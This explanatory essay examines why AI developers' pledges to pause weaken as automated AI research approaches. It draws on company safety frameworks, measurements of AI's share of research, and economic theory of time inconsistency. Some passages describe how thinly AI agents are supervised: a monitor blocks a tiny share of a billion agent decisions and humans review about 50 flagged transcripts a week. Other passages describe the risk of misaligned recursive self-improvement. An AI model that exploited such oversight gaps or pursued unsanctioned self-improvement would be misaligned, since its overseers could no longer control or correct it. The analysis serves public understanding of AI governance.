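# Why AI developers' pledges to pause weaken as automated AI research approaches

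## What developers have promised about automated AI research

The handful of companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems are known in the field as frontier developers. They include Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the models behind it, and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. A model is a program that gets its abilities from training, in which computers adjust a very large set of internal numbers until the program performs well on text and practice tasks. Each new model takes a great deal of skilled work. Researchers choose the training method, engineers write and repair the code, and both run experiments and test the results.

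Automated AI research means AI systems doing most or all of the work of AI research. A system that can build a better system may start a loop in which each generation builds the next, usually called recursive self-improvement. Some people hope that it would bring a breakthrough in AI safety, as Fortune (2026) reported in September. Researchers inside the companies have sounded more worried. In a statement that Fortune (2026) covered in July, they stressed the combination of recursive self-improvement with misalignment (a system's goals or behaviour departing from what its developers intend). They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress".

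A pause pledge is a developer's public promise to stop or delay specified AI work under a stated condition. Most pledges are part of a safety framework, a published policy in which the developer links dangerous capabilities to the safeguards it will require. A pledge's threshold is the level of AI research capability at which it should take effect. Anthropic published its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December. Each company writes its own framework, decides for itself whether a model has crossed a threshold, and can change the rules. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated officer propose changes and the board approves them.

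### Four kinds of pledge

The pledges differ mainly in what would end the pause. None of the three companies promises in its framework an outright stop, which would mean giving up automated AI research for good. The nearest thing to such a promise is a broader statement, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from 30 November 2026. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, wrote that they would sooner give up superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) altogether than create it if that meant losing "humanity's control over its own future". They proposed that all frontier developers accept limits on how far AI may exceed people, and that a developer prove its safeguards sufficient before it passes each new capability threshold.

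Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the two executives did not say where the first limit should be set, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary on the executives' statement, concluded that the statement amounts to having no limits. That seems too harsh on its demand for safeguards, which would bind a developer once somebody set a threshold. Until then, nobody could catch OpenAI violating that demand.

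A promise to stop until safeguards exist is more definite. The clearest example is in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Once a model reaches the level that the company calls Critical, OpenAI must "halt further development" "until we have specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard". A written plan alone should not be enough to resume development, although "specified" would allow that if read literally, because the framework elsewhere requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development. Under either reading, the decision stays within the company. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject it, and a committee of the board oversees the result.

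Anthropic's pledge depends on its rivals. An appendix to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) describes two situations in which the company would hold back a model that had crossed its AI research threshold. In the first, Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It would then delay until it could make a strong argument that it had contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believed that it had a significant lead. In the second, every competitor at or near the threshold can make a strong safety argument. Anthropic promises to match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and until it can, "we will delay AI development and deployment as needed to achieve this". In practice, then, a promise to stop if rivals do becomes a promise to match their caution, whether or not that caution includes a pause.

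Neither commitment covers the case where a close competitor has weak safeguards. Yet Anthropic worries most about this case in the introduction to the same policy, where it argues that if one developer paused alone, the least careful developers could set the pace. It says that situation does not yet exist but is likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic adds that it would "strongly consider" pausing in circumstances that the appendix leaves out, but does not promise to.

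Under a fixed wait, a developer keeps a newly trained model out of its own research for a set period, such as 14 days, and uses the time to test the model before it helps build a successor. Such a promise is easy to check and the length of the delay is known in advance, but the pause ends whether the tests went well or badly. Version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy instead allows the company to start using a model for large-scale, fully autonomous research first. Once the company determines that it has such a model in use, it has 30 days to publish a discussion of how the model changes its assessment of the risks.

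Two of these pledges are still in the companies' frameworks as of December 2026. One is Anthropic's set of commitments about competitors. The company has revised its policy since version 3.1, and version 3.3 took effect on 26 May, but Anthropic (2026) describes no changes to the AI research threshold or the appendix on competitors. The other is OpenAI's promise to halt at Critical, whose future is less certain. In May, OpenAI (2026) still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, announced that the company would "evolve" the framework but offered no new self-improvement threshold.

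Six weeks later the rewrite was still unfinished. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI said it was still working on a framework to turn such practices into rules. In November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which covers containing, testing and monitoring models from research to release. The April 2025 wording therefore appears to remain in force, though OpenAI has signalled that it will change. The November statement on superintelligence is a proposal to the industry. Neither OpenAI's 2025 framework nor version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy includes the fixed wait, so a company that observes one has separately decided to do so.

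### The thresholds as written

Anthropic would treat its threshold as crossed in either of two cases. The first is that its models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at competitive cost, which the company takes to mean within a factor of five. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, in which Anthropic observes or expects twice the rate of progress it would expect without significant AI contributions to research. Automation must also plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, so that the trend could lead to still faster progress.

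In Anthropic's example of the doubling, developers in an ordinary year use three times as much computing power as the year before, and their methods become three times as efficient. This multiplies the effective computing power behind a model by nine. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, multiplying effective computing power by 81. The company warns against confusing this with a doubling of researchers' productivity, because doubling the input to research does not necessarily double progress.

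OpenAI defines two capability levels, High and Critical. A model reaches High when its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with what those researchers could do in 2024. At that level, OpenAI promises stricter security controls but not a pause. Critical means recursive self-improvement, which OpenAI equates with fully automated AI research. The leading indicator is "a superhuman research-scientist agent". The lagging indicator is a generation of improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 (for example, four weeks). That pace must last for several months.

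A halt that depended on the lagging indicator alone would begin when the process it should interrupt was already well along. At four weeks a generation, about three new generations of models would appear during three months of waiting for confirmation, each potentially better at research than the one before. OpenAI's leading indicator could trigger the halt sooner, but it has no set figure, so the company would have to judge when an AI researcher had become superhuman.

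Google DeepMind also sets two levels for machine-learning research and development in the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. A model reaches one if developers have used it to make AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate, though Google DeepMind does not put a number on "substantially". A model reaches the other if it could fully automate the work of any Google team engaged in improving AI, at roughly comparable total cost.

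These definitions would take effect at different points. If automation tripled a company's progress, the company would be past Anthropic's doubling but well short of OpenAI's fivefold speed-up, so the same facts could oblige one developer to act but not another. OpenAI also measures against its 2024 progress, which is on record, while Anthropic measures against the progress it would have made without much help from AI, which can only be estimated.

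Anthropic had this difficulty with an older, lower threshold. In March 2025 it split its AI research threshold into two levels, the lower being the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. In February 2026 it determined that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached the lower level, but conceded that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and "requires assessments that are more subjective than we would like". Version 3.1 has no separate entry-level threshold, although the company writes that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured ones.

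### How near the threshold is

The best public figure on how much AI research AI already does comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026. The report covers AI's share of AI research, the oversight of AI agents and the division of computing power. Its headline estimate was that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). That estimate is for August 2026, and the figure for February was under 1%.

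A Chinese technology news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes how Anthropic measured AI's role in its model development. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other internal documents, and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level of detail. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and separate Claude models graded the result on a scale from the research group Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works with no human intervention. At the level just below AL5, AI completes most of a task from a high-level instruction and a person only supervises. Anthropic found that AI collaborated on or led more than 90% of the measured work, but none of the work reached AL5.

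Supervision can be thin at this scale. According to IT之家, Anthropic's AI agents made over a billion decisions in August, and a live monitoring system blocked about 0.002% of them. A second system, which examines work after it is done, flagged around 100,000 transcripts a week and passed the 50 or so most urgent to human reviewers.

Claude graded itself for this estimate and may have been too generous or too strict. But a constant bias would not explain a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months, if Anthropic graded both months the same way. The sample covers only one company and came from written records, which probably miss part of what senior researchers do, such as talking a colleague out of a bad idea or deciding which line of work to spend the next month on.

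More importantly, the figure measures who does the work, while Anthropic's "dramatic acceleration" test concerns how fast AI improves. If the 26% corresponded to 26% of the working time, and Claude now did that part instantly while everything else took as long as before, the whole would take 74% of the old time. That would be a speed-up of about 1.35 times, far from a doubling. The real speed-up could be larger, since AI also helps with most of the remaining work, or smaller, if people spend the time they save checking Claude's results or waiting for experiments to finish. METR, an outside group, tried to measure the speed-up directly in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the assessors found most informative.

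Fortune reported that in September 2026 OpenAI considered it had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. The company aimed to have an automated AI researcher, able to set its own questions and run experiments with less supervision, by March 2028. Such a system need not be superhuman, so it could fall short of Critical. Still, OpenAI has promised to halt at fully automated AI research, and it is publicly aiming to build something close to that within fifteen months.

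OpenAI and Anthropic both wrote their first pledges when automated AI research was still far off. OpenAI drew up most of its framework in December 2023, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in cybersecurity, another area the framework covers, for its upcoming Astra model. Eleven days later, it announced that it was rewriting the framework. Anthropic dropped its unconditional commitment to pause in February 2026, two weeks after it admitted how hard its lower research threshold had become to rule out. Both companies cited new knowledge, which is a legitimate reason to revise a policy. But if the revisions come just as the companies reach their thresholds, new knowledge may not fully explain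 them.

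## Why a sincere promise can stop being the best choice

A developer can sincerely pledge to pause because that is its best choice at the time, then find at the threshold that it would do better to break the pledge, even though nothing unforeseen has happened. Economists call this problem time inconsistency. It can arise because people become more impatient about a sacrifice as it gets closer. It can also arise because much of a promise's benefit comes from people believing it, so less benefit remains once they have acted on it. Both could weaken a pause pledge, but the second probably matters more.

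### Impatience as the date gets closer

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, considered a person who plans how to spread a fixed stock of consumption over the coming years and can revise the plan at any time. This person gives less weight to pleasures and pains the further off they are, so the weight given to a particular date changes as it approaches, even if nothing else does. Strotz found that the person would generally not stick to the plan, even if all their expectations came true.

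Suppose someone gives full weight to what happens now, 50% to what happens in a year and 45% to what happens in two years. They consider a task that will take 10 units of effort next year and bring 15 units of benefit the year after. Today the effort counts as 5 and the benefit as 6.75, so they plan to do it. A year later the effort is immediate and counts as 10, while the benefit counts as 7.5, so they put the task off. Strotz proved that plans are safe from such reversals only if each further year of delay reduces the weight by the same proportion. With weights of 100%, 90% and 81%, for instance, the person would plan to do the task and still choose to do it a year later.

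People who know they will change their minds can precommit by removing the tempting option or arranging a penalty for choosing it. Strotz thought they would precommit more often if the future were less uncertain, since uncertainty makes it valuable to keep options open. They can also practise what he called consistent planning, which means ruling out every plan they would later abandon and choosing the best of the rest.

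Strotz opened his paper with the lines from the *Odyssey* in which Odysseus asks his crew to tie him up so tightly that he cannot move. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy released in February 2026, used the same image. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) acknowledged that people had easily got the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for this. The new version looks more like consistent planning. Anthropic explained that some of the old policy's safeguards might be impossible for one company to implement alone, and that it wanted unilateral commitments that were difficult but achievable.

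Growing impatience could help explain why a company abandons a pledge. A board might approve a delay in 2023 that it expects to take effect in 2027, then find the same delay much harder to accept when it would hold up next month's release. However, there is little evidence on whether AI developers discount the future this way, and even a perfectly patient developer could want to break its pledge.

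### Promises that work by being believed

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) describes a government that does not want houses built on a flood plain. If it announces that it will never build dams or levees there, and people believe it, nobody will live there. But once houses exist, protecting them is worth the cost. People foresee that the government will give in, so they build the houses, and the government ends up paying for flood defences.

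Kydland and Prescott's other example, patents, is closer to a pause pledge. A government promises inventors a temporary monopoly so that they will invest in research. Once an invention exists, the government could cancel the patent and let everybody use the invention freely, without losing any of the research that produced it. But inventors who expected this would not have done the research. Kydland and Prescott pointed out that few people would seriously recommend such a policy, even though cancelling the patent is the government's best choice at the time.

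The government in these examples means well and considers the whole future each time it decides. As the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences explained in *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), written when the two economists won the Nobel prize, the result requires only that people act beforehand on what they expect the government to do later. It can arise even when the government shares its citizens' aims and nothing unforeseen happens.

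Kydland and Prescott's two-period version makes the missing incentive precise. Let x₁ be what people do in the first period, x₂ what they do in the second, π₂ the policy that the government carries out in the second period, and S the welfare of society, which depends on all of these. People choose x₁ partly according to the π₂ they expect. A government that could bind itself in advance would therefore take the following term into account when it chose π₂:

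∂x₁/∂π₂ × (∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ × ∂x₂/∂x₁)

The part before the brackets is how much the expected policy changes people's early behaviour. The brackets contain the effect of that change on welfare, both directly and through what people do later. A government that waits until the second period to choose its policy leaves out the whole term, because x₁ is already fixed by then. The term is zero, and the problem disappears, only if early behaviour does not respond to the expected policy or does not affect welfare.

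For a pause pledge, π₂ is the decision to stop or continue at the threshold. The early behaviour, x₁, is how others treat the developer before then: whether researchers join it, whether customers and officials trust it, and how strictly governments regulate it. The developer can benefit from this treatment for years before the pledge requires it to give up much.

Anthropic's history fits this order of events. The company hoped in 2023 that its policy would encourage rivals to adopt similar ones and would inform later laws, and it reports that both happened. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, counted 11 other companies with such frameworks and described them as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union. These laws require developers to publish and follow a process for managing risk, but according to Karnofsky, no government has come close to requiring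 them to pause under certain circumstances.

The larger burdens became clear later. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards, which protect against the theft of its models and their misuse to make chemical or biological weapons, and it considered the burden reasonable. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve the security required beyond that level in time without pausing AI development, potentially for years, or restricting the company's work to a similar effect. Anthropic's leadership thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the capabilities that would require this security within two years.

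People disagree about how much of the early benefit depended on belief in a pause. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one reader wrote that many people had relied on the promise, including when they chose their careers. Karnofsky replied that this was probably true to some extent, but he had seen surprisingly few specific examples. Another reader estimated that around 60% of the talent and funding in AI safety had gone to plans that relied on capability tests and company commitments, rather than to campaigns for direct limits on AI progress. If so, the pledges may have helped keep regulation light. Karnofsky answered that he had seen almost no political appetite for an immediate slowdown, so regulation might have been just as light without the pledges.

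He also argued that the main aims of these policies never depended on ironclad promises. A company would work hard on its safeguards just to avoid the embarrassment of missing a public target, and legislators could copy practices that companies had already adopted. If he is right, a developer could have had many of the benefits without appearing to promise a pause. But some of Anthropic's employees seem to have thought the appearance mattered. One commenter recalled them saying more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast.

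In Kydland and Prescott's theory, the government wants the same things as its citizens. An AI developer has an extra reason to break its promise, because it would bear only part of the harm from an AI disaster and could keep much of the profit from moving ahead.

### When a developer would keep its pledge

At the threshold, a developer must choose between stopping as promised and continuing. It does better to keep the pledge if:

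K + s·p·H ≥ G + q·L + F

The left side shows the reasons to stop. K is the penalty for breaking the pledge, such as the loss of staff or public trust. H is the size of the possible disaster, and p is the added chance of it from continuing. The developer may care about only part of the harm, and s is the share it counts.

The right side contains the reasons to continue. G is what the developer gains by continuing. The variable q is the added chance that a rival wins because of the pause, and L is the developer's loss if that happens. F is the financial cost of stopping, such as paying for computers that the developer no longer uses fully.

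The figures below are illustrative. Nobody has measured these quantities, and the units serve only to compare them with each other.

| | Far from the threshold | Near the threshold |
|---|---:|---:|
| Penalty for breaking the pledge (K) | 3 | 3 |
| Expected harm avoided, as the developer counts it (s·p·H) | 4 | 12 |
| **Total reasons to stop** | **7** | **15** |
| Gain from continuing (G) | 2 | 10 |
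| Expected loss to a rival (q·L) | 2 | 18 |
| Financial cost of stopping (F) | 1 | 4 |
| **Total reasons to continue** | **5** | **32** |

If the pledge took effect far from the threshold, the developer would keep it, because its reasons to pause outweigh its reasons to continue by 7 to 5. Near the threshold, the developer would break it, because its reasons to continue outweigh its reasons to pause by 32 to 15. The expected harm from continuing has tripled, but the reasons to continue have grown more than sixfold. A developer could therefore worry more about safety than it did when it made the pledge and still refuse to pause.

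The share of the harm that a developer counts, s, makes a large difference. Suppose that H is 200 and that p rises from 5% to 15% as the threshold approaches. A developer that counted all of the harm would put 30 on the left side, instead of the 12 it would put there if s were 0.4, and would narrowly keep its pledge, by 33 to 32. A developer that counted only 40% of the harm would also narrowly keep its pledge, by 15 to 14, if pausing carried no risk of losing to a rival.

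These changes create time inconsistency only when the promise also brings early benefits. Without those benefits, a developer that foresaw the changes would not promise to stop. Suppose that being believed is worth 25 to the developer, on a scale where making no pledge and continuing at the threshold is worth zero.

If the developer makes the pledge and keeps it, it receives the 25 and avoids expected harm worth 12, but gives up 32 by stopping, for a total of 5. If it breaks the pledge, it receives the 25 and incurs the penalty of 3, for a total of 22. If nobody believes the pledge, the developer never receives the 25, so making and breaking the pledge yields -3.

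At the outset, a developer that could bind itself would make a pledge and keep it, since 5 is better than 0. By the time it reaches the threshold, it has already received the 25 and will not lose it by continuing. It would now lose a further 20 on balance by stopping, but only 3 by breaking the pledge. Its best choice is therefore to continue, even if it foresaw every number from the start.

The developer can get the 22 only if outsiders don't realize that it would break its pledge. If they did, they would not believe the pledge, and the developer would do best to make none. It would then get 0 instead of the 5 it would have gained from a pledge it could not break, and the world would lose the pause. In this example, the developer would stop only if K rose from 3 to at least 20. One way to achieve that is a commitment device, an arrangement made in advance that removes the option of breaking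 a promise or raises the penalty for breaking it. Damage to the developer's reputation could also raise K, if people who felt deceived refused to trust its later promises.

In practice, outsiders will probably be unsure whether a developer will keep its pledge. Suppose that the benefit of pledging rises in proportion to how likely they think it is to do so, so that a 50% chance brings half of the 25. A developer that will break its pledge then gains from making one if outsiders put that chance above 12%, while a developer that will keep its pledge gains only if they put it above 80%. Between 12% and 80%, only a developer that will break its pledge gains from making one.

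The developer may also be able to avoid pausing by deciding that its model has not reached the threshold. If outsiders accepted that judgement, the developer would keep the benefit of the pledge and avoid the penalty for breaking it. Karnofsky wrote that under the old policy he had felt an "enormous amount of pressure" to declare that Anthropic's models lacked the relevant capabilities. He did not think that the company had made unreasonable decisions as a result. But since each developer judges its own models, the temptation to break a pledge may affect its measurements well before it affects its published policy.

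### Learning, lying and changes of leadership

Besides time inconsistency, a developer might drop a pledge because it learned something new, because it was lying from the beginning, or because different people took charge. These explanations call for different responses, but they can be hard to tell apart.

A developer can act on what it learns and still keep its promise if the promise allows for it. Kydland and Prescott noted that a plan can state in advance how each decision will depend on what happens. For example, a developer that promises to stop until it has adequate safeguards can resume work as soon as it finds them. If the developer wants an exception that the pledge does not contain, and it could have included that exception at the start but doing so would have put supporters off, it is probably going back on the promise rather than learning from experience.

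Anthropic's revision of February 2026 is a hard case. The company had found its capability levels much more ambiguous than expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that they were safe, but the tests did not show that they were dangerous either. Laboratory studies took so long that more capable models had appeared before the studies ended. Karnofsky described the revision as mainly a matter of learning from design flaws.

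Anthropic also wanted to avoid pausing alone while its rivals continued, a problem people had foreseen in 2023. METR suggested an escape clause for this situation in the post that introduced responsible scaling policies. Anthropic's first policy contained a narrow one, for an "extreme emergency", and according to Williams and Freund the second version broadened it. Karnofsky wrote that the poor prospects for regulation were not a recent discovery. So Anthropic learned later that the tests were ambiguous, but the disadvantage of pausing alone was already known. Anthropic could have said from the start that it would pause only if its rivals did too. One of Karnofsky's critics made the same point, and considered that a very different promise from the one employees had described to him.

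Karnofsky replied that he had always expected the policy to change, perhaps beyond recognition. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, so nobody could have expected the wording to stay fixed. Some commenters concluded that a company that can rewrite a rule whenever it likes has not committed to anything. They may be right about the company's obligations, but early support depends on what outsiders believe. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a commitment as credible when others believe its maker will follow through. By that definition, a promise can be credible even if its maker is free to withdraw it, and it can bring all the benefits of a firmer one.

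A liar plans from the start to collect those benefits and then break the promise. In the example, a liar ends up with 22, the same as a sincere developer that changes its mind at the threshold. Their actions may look identical, so to tell them apart, outsiders would need evidence of what the developer intended when it made the promise.

OpenAI made an older promise, to be open. On 2 January 2016, soon after the company's launch, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever wrote to Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman that it would make sense to become less open as the company got closer to building AI. In the email, which Internal Tech Emails reproduced, he added that sharing everything was still "the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term for recruitment purposes". OpenAI published the email in 2024, after Musk sued the company for abandoning its original mission. Fortune's *OpenAI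 emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024) reported that Musk had accepted the plan to become less open.

This looks like a plan to attract recruits with a policy that the company already expected to drop. But Sutskever also wrote that the "open" in the company's name meant that everyone should benefit from AI, not that OpenAI had to share its science. He gave a reason unrelated to recruitment, too. If safe AI turned out to be harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything could help someone unscrupulous with a great deal of hardware. Whether he misled recruits depends on what the company told them about how long the openness would last. If the company knew that they expected the openness to be permanent and said nothing, it deceived them, even if each of its public statements was true.

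New leaders may also break a promise their predecessors made because they care less about safety or more about money. Outsiders can allow for this possibility when they first hear a pledge, just as people in Kydland and Prescott's theory adjust their expectations as soon as a new administration takes over.

Karnofsky's role shows how blurred this category can be. He began advising Anthropic on its policy about a year after the company adopted it, joined full time in January 2025 and then pushed for about a year to remove its implied promise to pause. To that extent, a newcomer undid a promise that others had made. But he had worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea behind the policy, and Anthropic still had the same chief executive, Dario Amodei. Karnofsky's arrival may help explain when the change came, but Anthropic's leaders had to agree to it.

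Strotz would have seen less difference between a new leader and an old one with new preferences. He wrote that a person over time is "an infinity of individuals", and compared them to brothers who share an estate. The oldest brother decides how to divide each year's income, and everyone knows that he will be the next to die. He can foresee that each new head of the family will favour different people. A board that expects its successors to abandon a pledge faces much the same problem as a board that expects to abandon it itself. A change of leadership is a separate explanation only if it brings in aims that nobody had reason to expect.

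### Intending what one expects to have no reason to do

Someone who foresees wanting to break a promise may have trouble making it sincerely. Kavka (1983), in *The Toxin Puzzle*, imagined a billionaire who shows you a vial of toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink it the next afternoon. A perfect brain scanner will check your intention, and if you have it, you will receive the money in the morning. You may then change your mind and keep the money without drinking the toxin.

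A day of illness seems worth enduring for a million dollars, so you would happily drink the toxin if you had to. But by the afternoon you will already have the money or have failed to get it, and drinking will not change that. You will then have no reason to drink and a good reason not to. You know this at midnight, which makes it hard to form the intention that would earn you the money. You cannot plan to form the intention now and change your mind later, because someone with that plan does not intend to drink. The contract also rules out hypnosis and outside incentives, such as a legal agreement to give away all your money if you do not drink.

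Kavka concluded that people cannot form an intention just because they want to have it. An intention is a disposition to act, based on reasons for the act itself, so a reward for having the intention is not enough to produce it. He compared this with belief, which depends on evidence, so people cannot believe something merely because they would be rewarded for believing it. In *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs*, Mele noted that most commentators had asked whether such an intention would be rational, and argued that the puzzle also raises questions about what intending is. If the limit comes from what intending is, a person could not get around it merely by being willing to act irrationally.

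The leaders of an AI company who had worked through the figures above would be in a similar position. They would see that by the time they reached the threshold, they would already have the benefits of the pledge and would lose more by stopping than by breaking their word. If Kavka is right, they could want to stop, and could announce that they would stop, but they could not straightforwardly intend to stop.

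Drinking the toxin achieves nothing, however, whereas pausing lowers the chance of a disaster. Leaders therefore always have some reason to pause, and they can sincerely intend to do so if they think this reason might prevail. They might expect rivals to pause too, or underestimate how much money will be at stake. They might also find it unbearable to break their word, which would raise K. Sincerity comes most easily to leaders who are unusually attached to their promises or who have not thought carefully about what the threshold will be like. For the second group, sincerity does not make a pledge more likely to last.

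Some philosophers, including David Gauthier, have argued that a rational person should judge a plan as a whole instead of reconsidering each step. On this view, you should carry out a promise if making and keeping it leaves you better off than never having made it. So you should drink the toxin, because a day's illness and a million dollars are better than neither, and the developer should stop, because 5 is better than 0. This would solve the problem for anyone who accepted the view and acted on it. But a developer at the threshold can no longer choose never to have made the pledge. It must now decide between 5 and 22, and would need a strong commitment to the original plan to accept 5.

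Outsiders also lack Kavka's perfect scanner. Wapner (2024) reconsidered the billionaire's offer with a lie detector that makes mistakes, and cited estimates that current methods correctly identify both true and false statements about 70 to 80% of the time. At that accuracy, someone who did not intend to drink the toxin could lie about it and pass 20 to 30% of the time. People who judge a pause pledge have only the developer's words and conduct to go on, and do not know how often their judgments are wrong.

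## What a developer gains and risks by continuing as the threshold nears

A developer's gain from continuing and the harm it would prevent by stopping both depend on what its models can do. In the condition for keeping a pledge, G is the gain and s·p·H is the expected harm, as the developer counts it. In the numerical example, both grow by 8 as the threshold approaches, so if nothing else changed, the developer would still keep its pledge, by 15 to 13. It breaks the pledge because of rivals and money. These would matter less if, in reality, the danger grew faster than the gain, and more if it grew more slowly.

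### What a three-month pause costs

A developer working at its ordinary speed, with little help from AI, loses three months of progress if it pauses for three months. If AI makes its research 1.2 times as fast, it loses 3.6 months of ordinary progress in the same pause. At twice the ordinary speed it loses 6 months, and at ten times it loses 30. Keeping a promise to pause for three months therefore means giving up more than eight times as much progress at ten times the ordinary speed as at 1.2 times.

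Some pledges might stop only the automated research and let people continue theirs. The developer would then lose only the extra progress that AI had provided. For a three-month pause, that is 0.6 months of progress at ordinary speed if AI had made research 1.2 times as fast, 3 months if twice as fast, and 27 months if ten times as fast. The loss is almost nothing at first, but near full automation it is nearly as large as the loss from stopping all research.

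These figures measure the loss on the day the pause ends, but the loss can grow afterwards because a three-month pause makes everything that follows three months late. Suppose a developer pauses when AI has raised its research speed to 1.2 times the ordinary rate, and that speed later settles at ten times the ordinary rate. The developer will then be about 30 months of ordinary progress behind where it would have been, the same gap as if it had paused late. An early pause therefore means a small loss mainly for a developer that doesn't look that far ahead. Near the threshold the whole loss comes at once, so the impatience Strotz described would make a late pause harder to accept even if the eventual gap were the same.

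### Whether faster research leads to still faster research

A rise from twice the ordinary speed to ten times is much more likely if each improvement in AI helps bring the next one sooner. Forethought, a research organisation, examined this possibility in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). It assumed that AI systems did all the research on a fixed stock of computers, so progress could come only from better software, such as training methods, model designs and data.

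The result depends on the returns parameter, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Efficiency here means how much useful work AI does with a given amount of computing power. Forethought counts an improvement in ability as a doubling if it adds as much to AI's output as doubling efficiency would.

When efficiency doubles, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, but the next doubling takes more work because the easiest improvements have already been made. Forethought illustrated this with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month and needs two papers for the first doubling. The table compares a case where each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last with one where it takes one and a half times as many.

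| Doubling | AI researchers | Papers and time if the work triples | Papers and time if the work grows by half |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First | 1 | 2 papers, 2 months | 2 papers, 2 months |
| Second | 2 | 6 papers, 3 months | 3 papers, 1.5 months |
| Third | 4 | 18 papers, 4.5 months | 4.5 papers, 1.1 months |

In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before but has twice as many researchers to do it, so it takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long. If r is 1, every doubling takes the same time, and if r is above 1, each takes less time than the last and growth accelerates. The middle column of times corresponds to an r of about 0.6 and the last column to about 1.7. If the pattern in the last column continued indefinitely, efficiency would become infinite after eight months, so physical limits would have to slow growth eventually.

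Progress can be fast for a while even if r is below 1. If the first doubling after full automation took a month and r were 0.7, the next four would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Forethought calculated that software would then improve about 30-fold in a little under a year. If r were 3, those four doublings would take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

Nobody has measured r for a company that has fully automated its research with AI, so Forethought relied on older data about human researchers. Epoch AI had estimated r at 1.4 for computer vision, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates in other fields ran from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. After allowing for kinds of improvement these figures leave out, Forethought guessed that r was between 1 and 4. It then lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2, because researchers had made the earlier gains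 while their computing power was growing, and a fixed supply would probably make new ideas harder to find and test.

That range includes both columns of the table. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, uses the same definition of r but warns of problems in applying it. A reader of a related forecast, *how quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, objected that formal presentation could make crude estimates look like real evidence. The objection seems fair for the exact figures, but the estimates do give a developer reason to take seriously the possibility that a month of research will soon be worth several times what it is worth now, which is enough to affect its choice.

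### How much faster Anthropic is improving its models

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published in November 2026, is the most direct evidence of such a speed-up at a frontier developer. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and AI use.

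The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. Scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Unreleased models were important to this result because they make it hard to argue that Anthropic's progress jumped once and then returned to its old rate. Someone who looked only at the public models could reach that conclusion, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR had the unreleased models' scores and knew when most employees had gained access to them, though it did not try them out itself.

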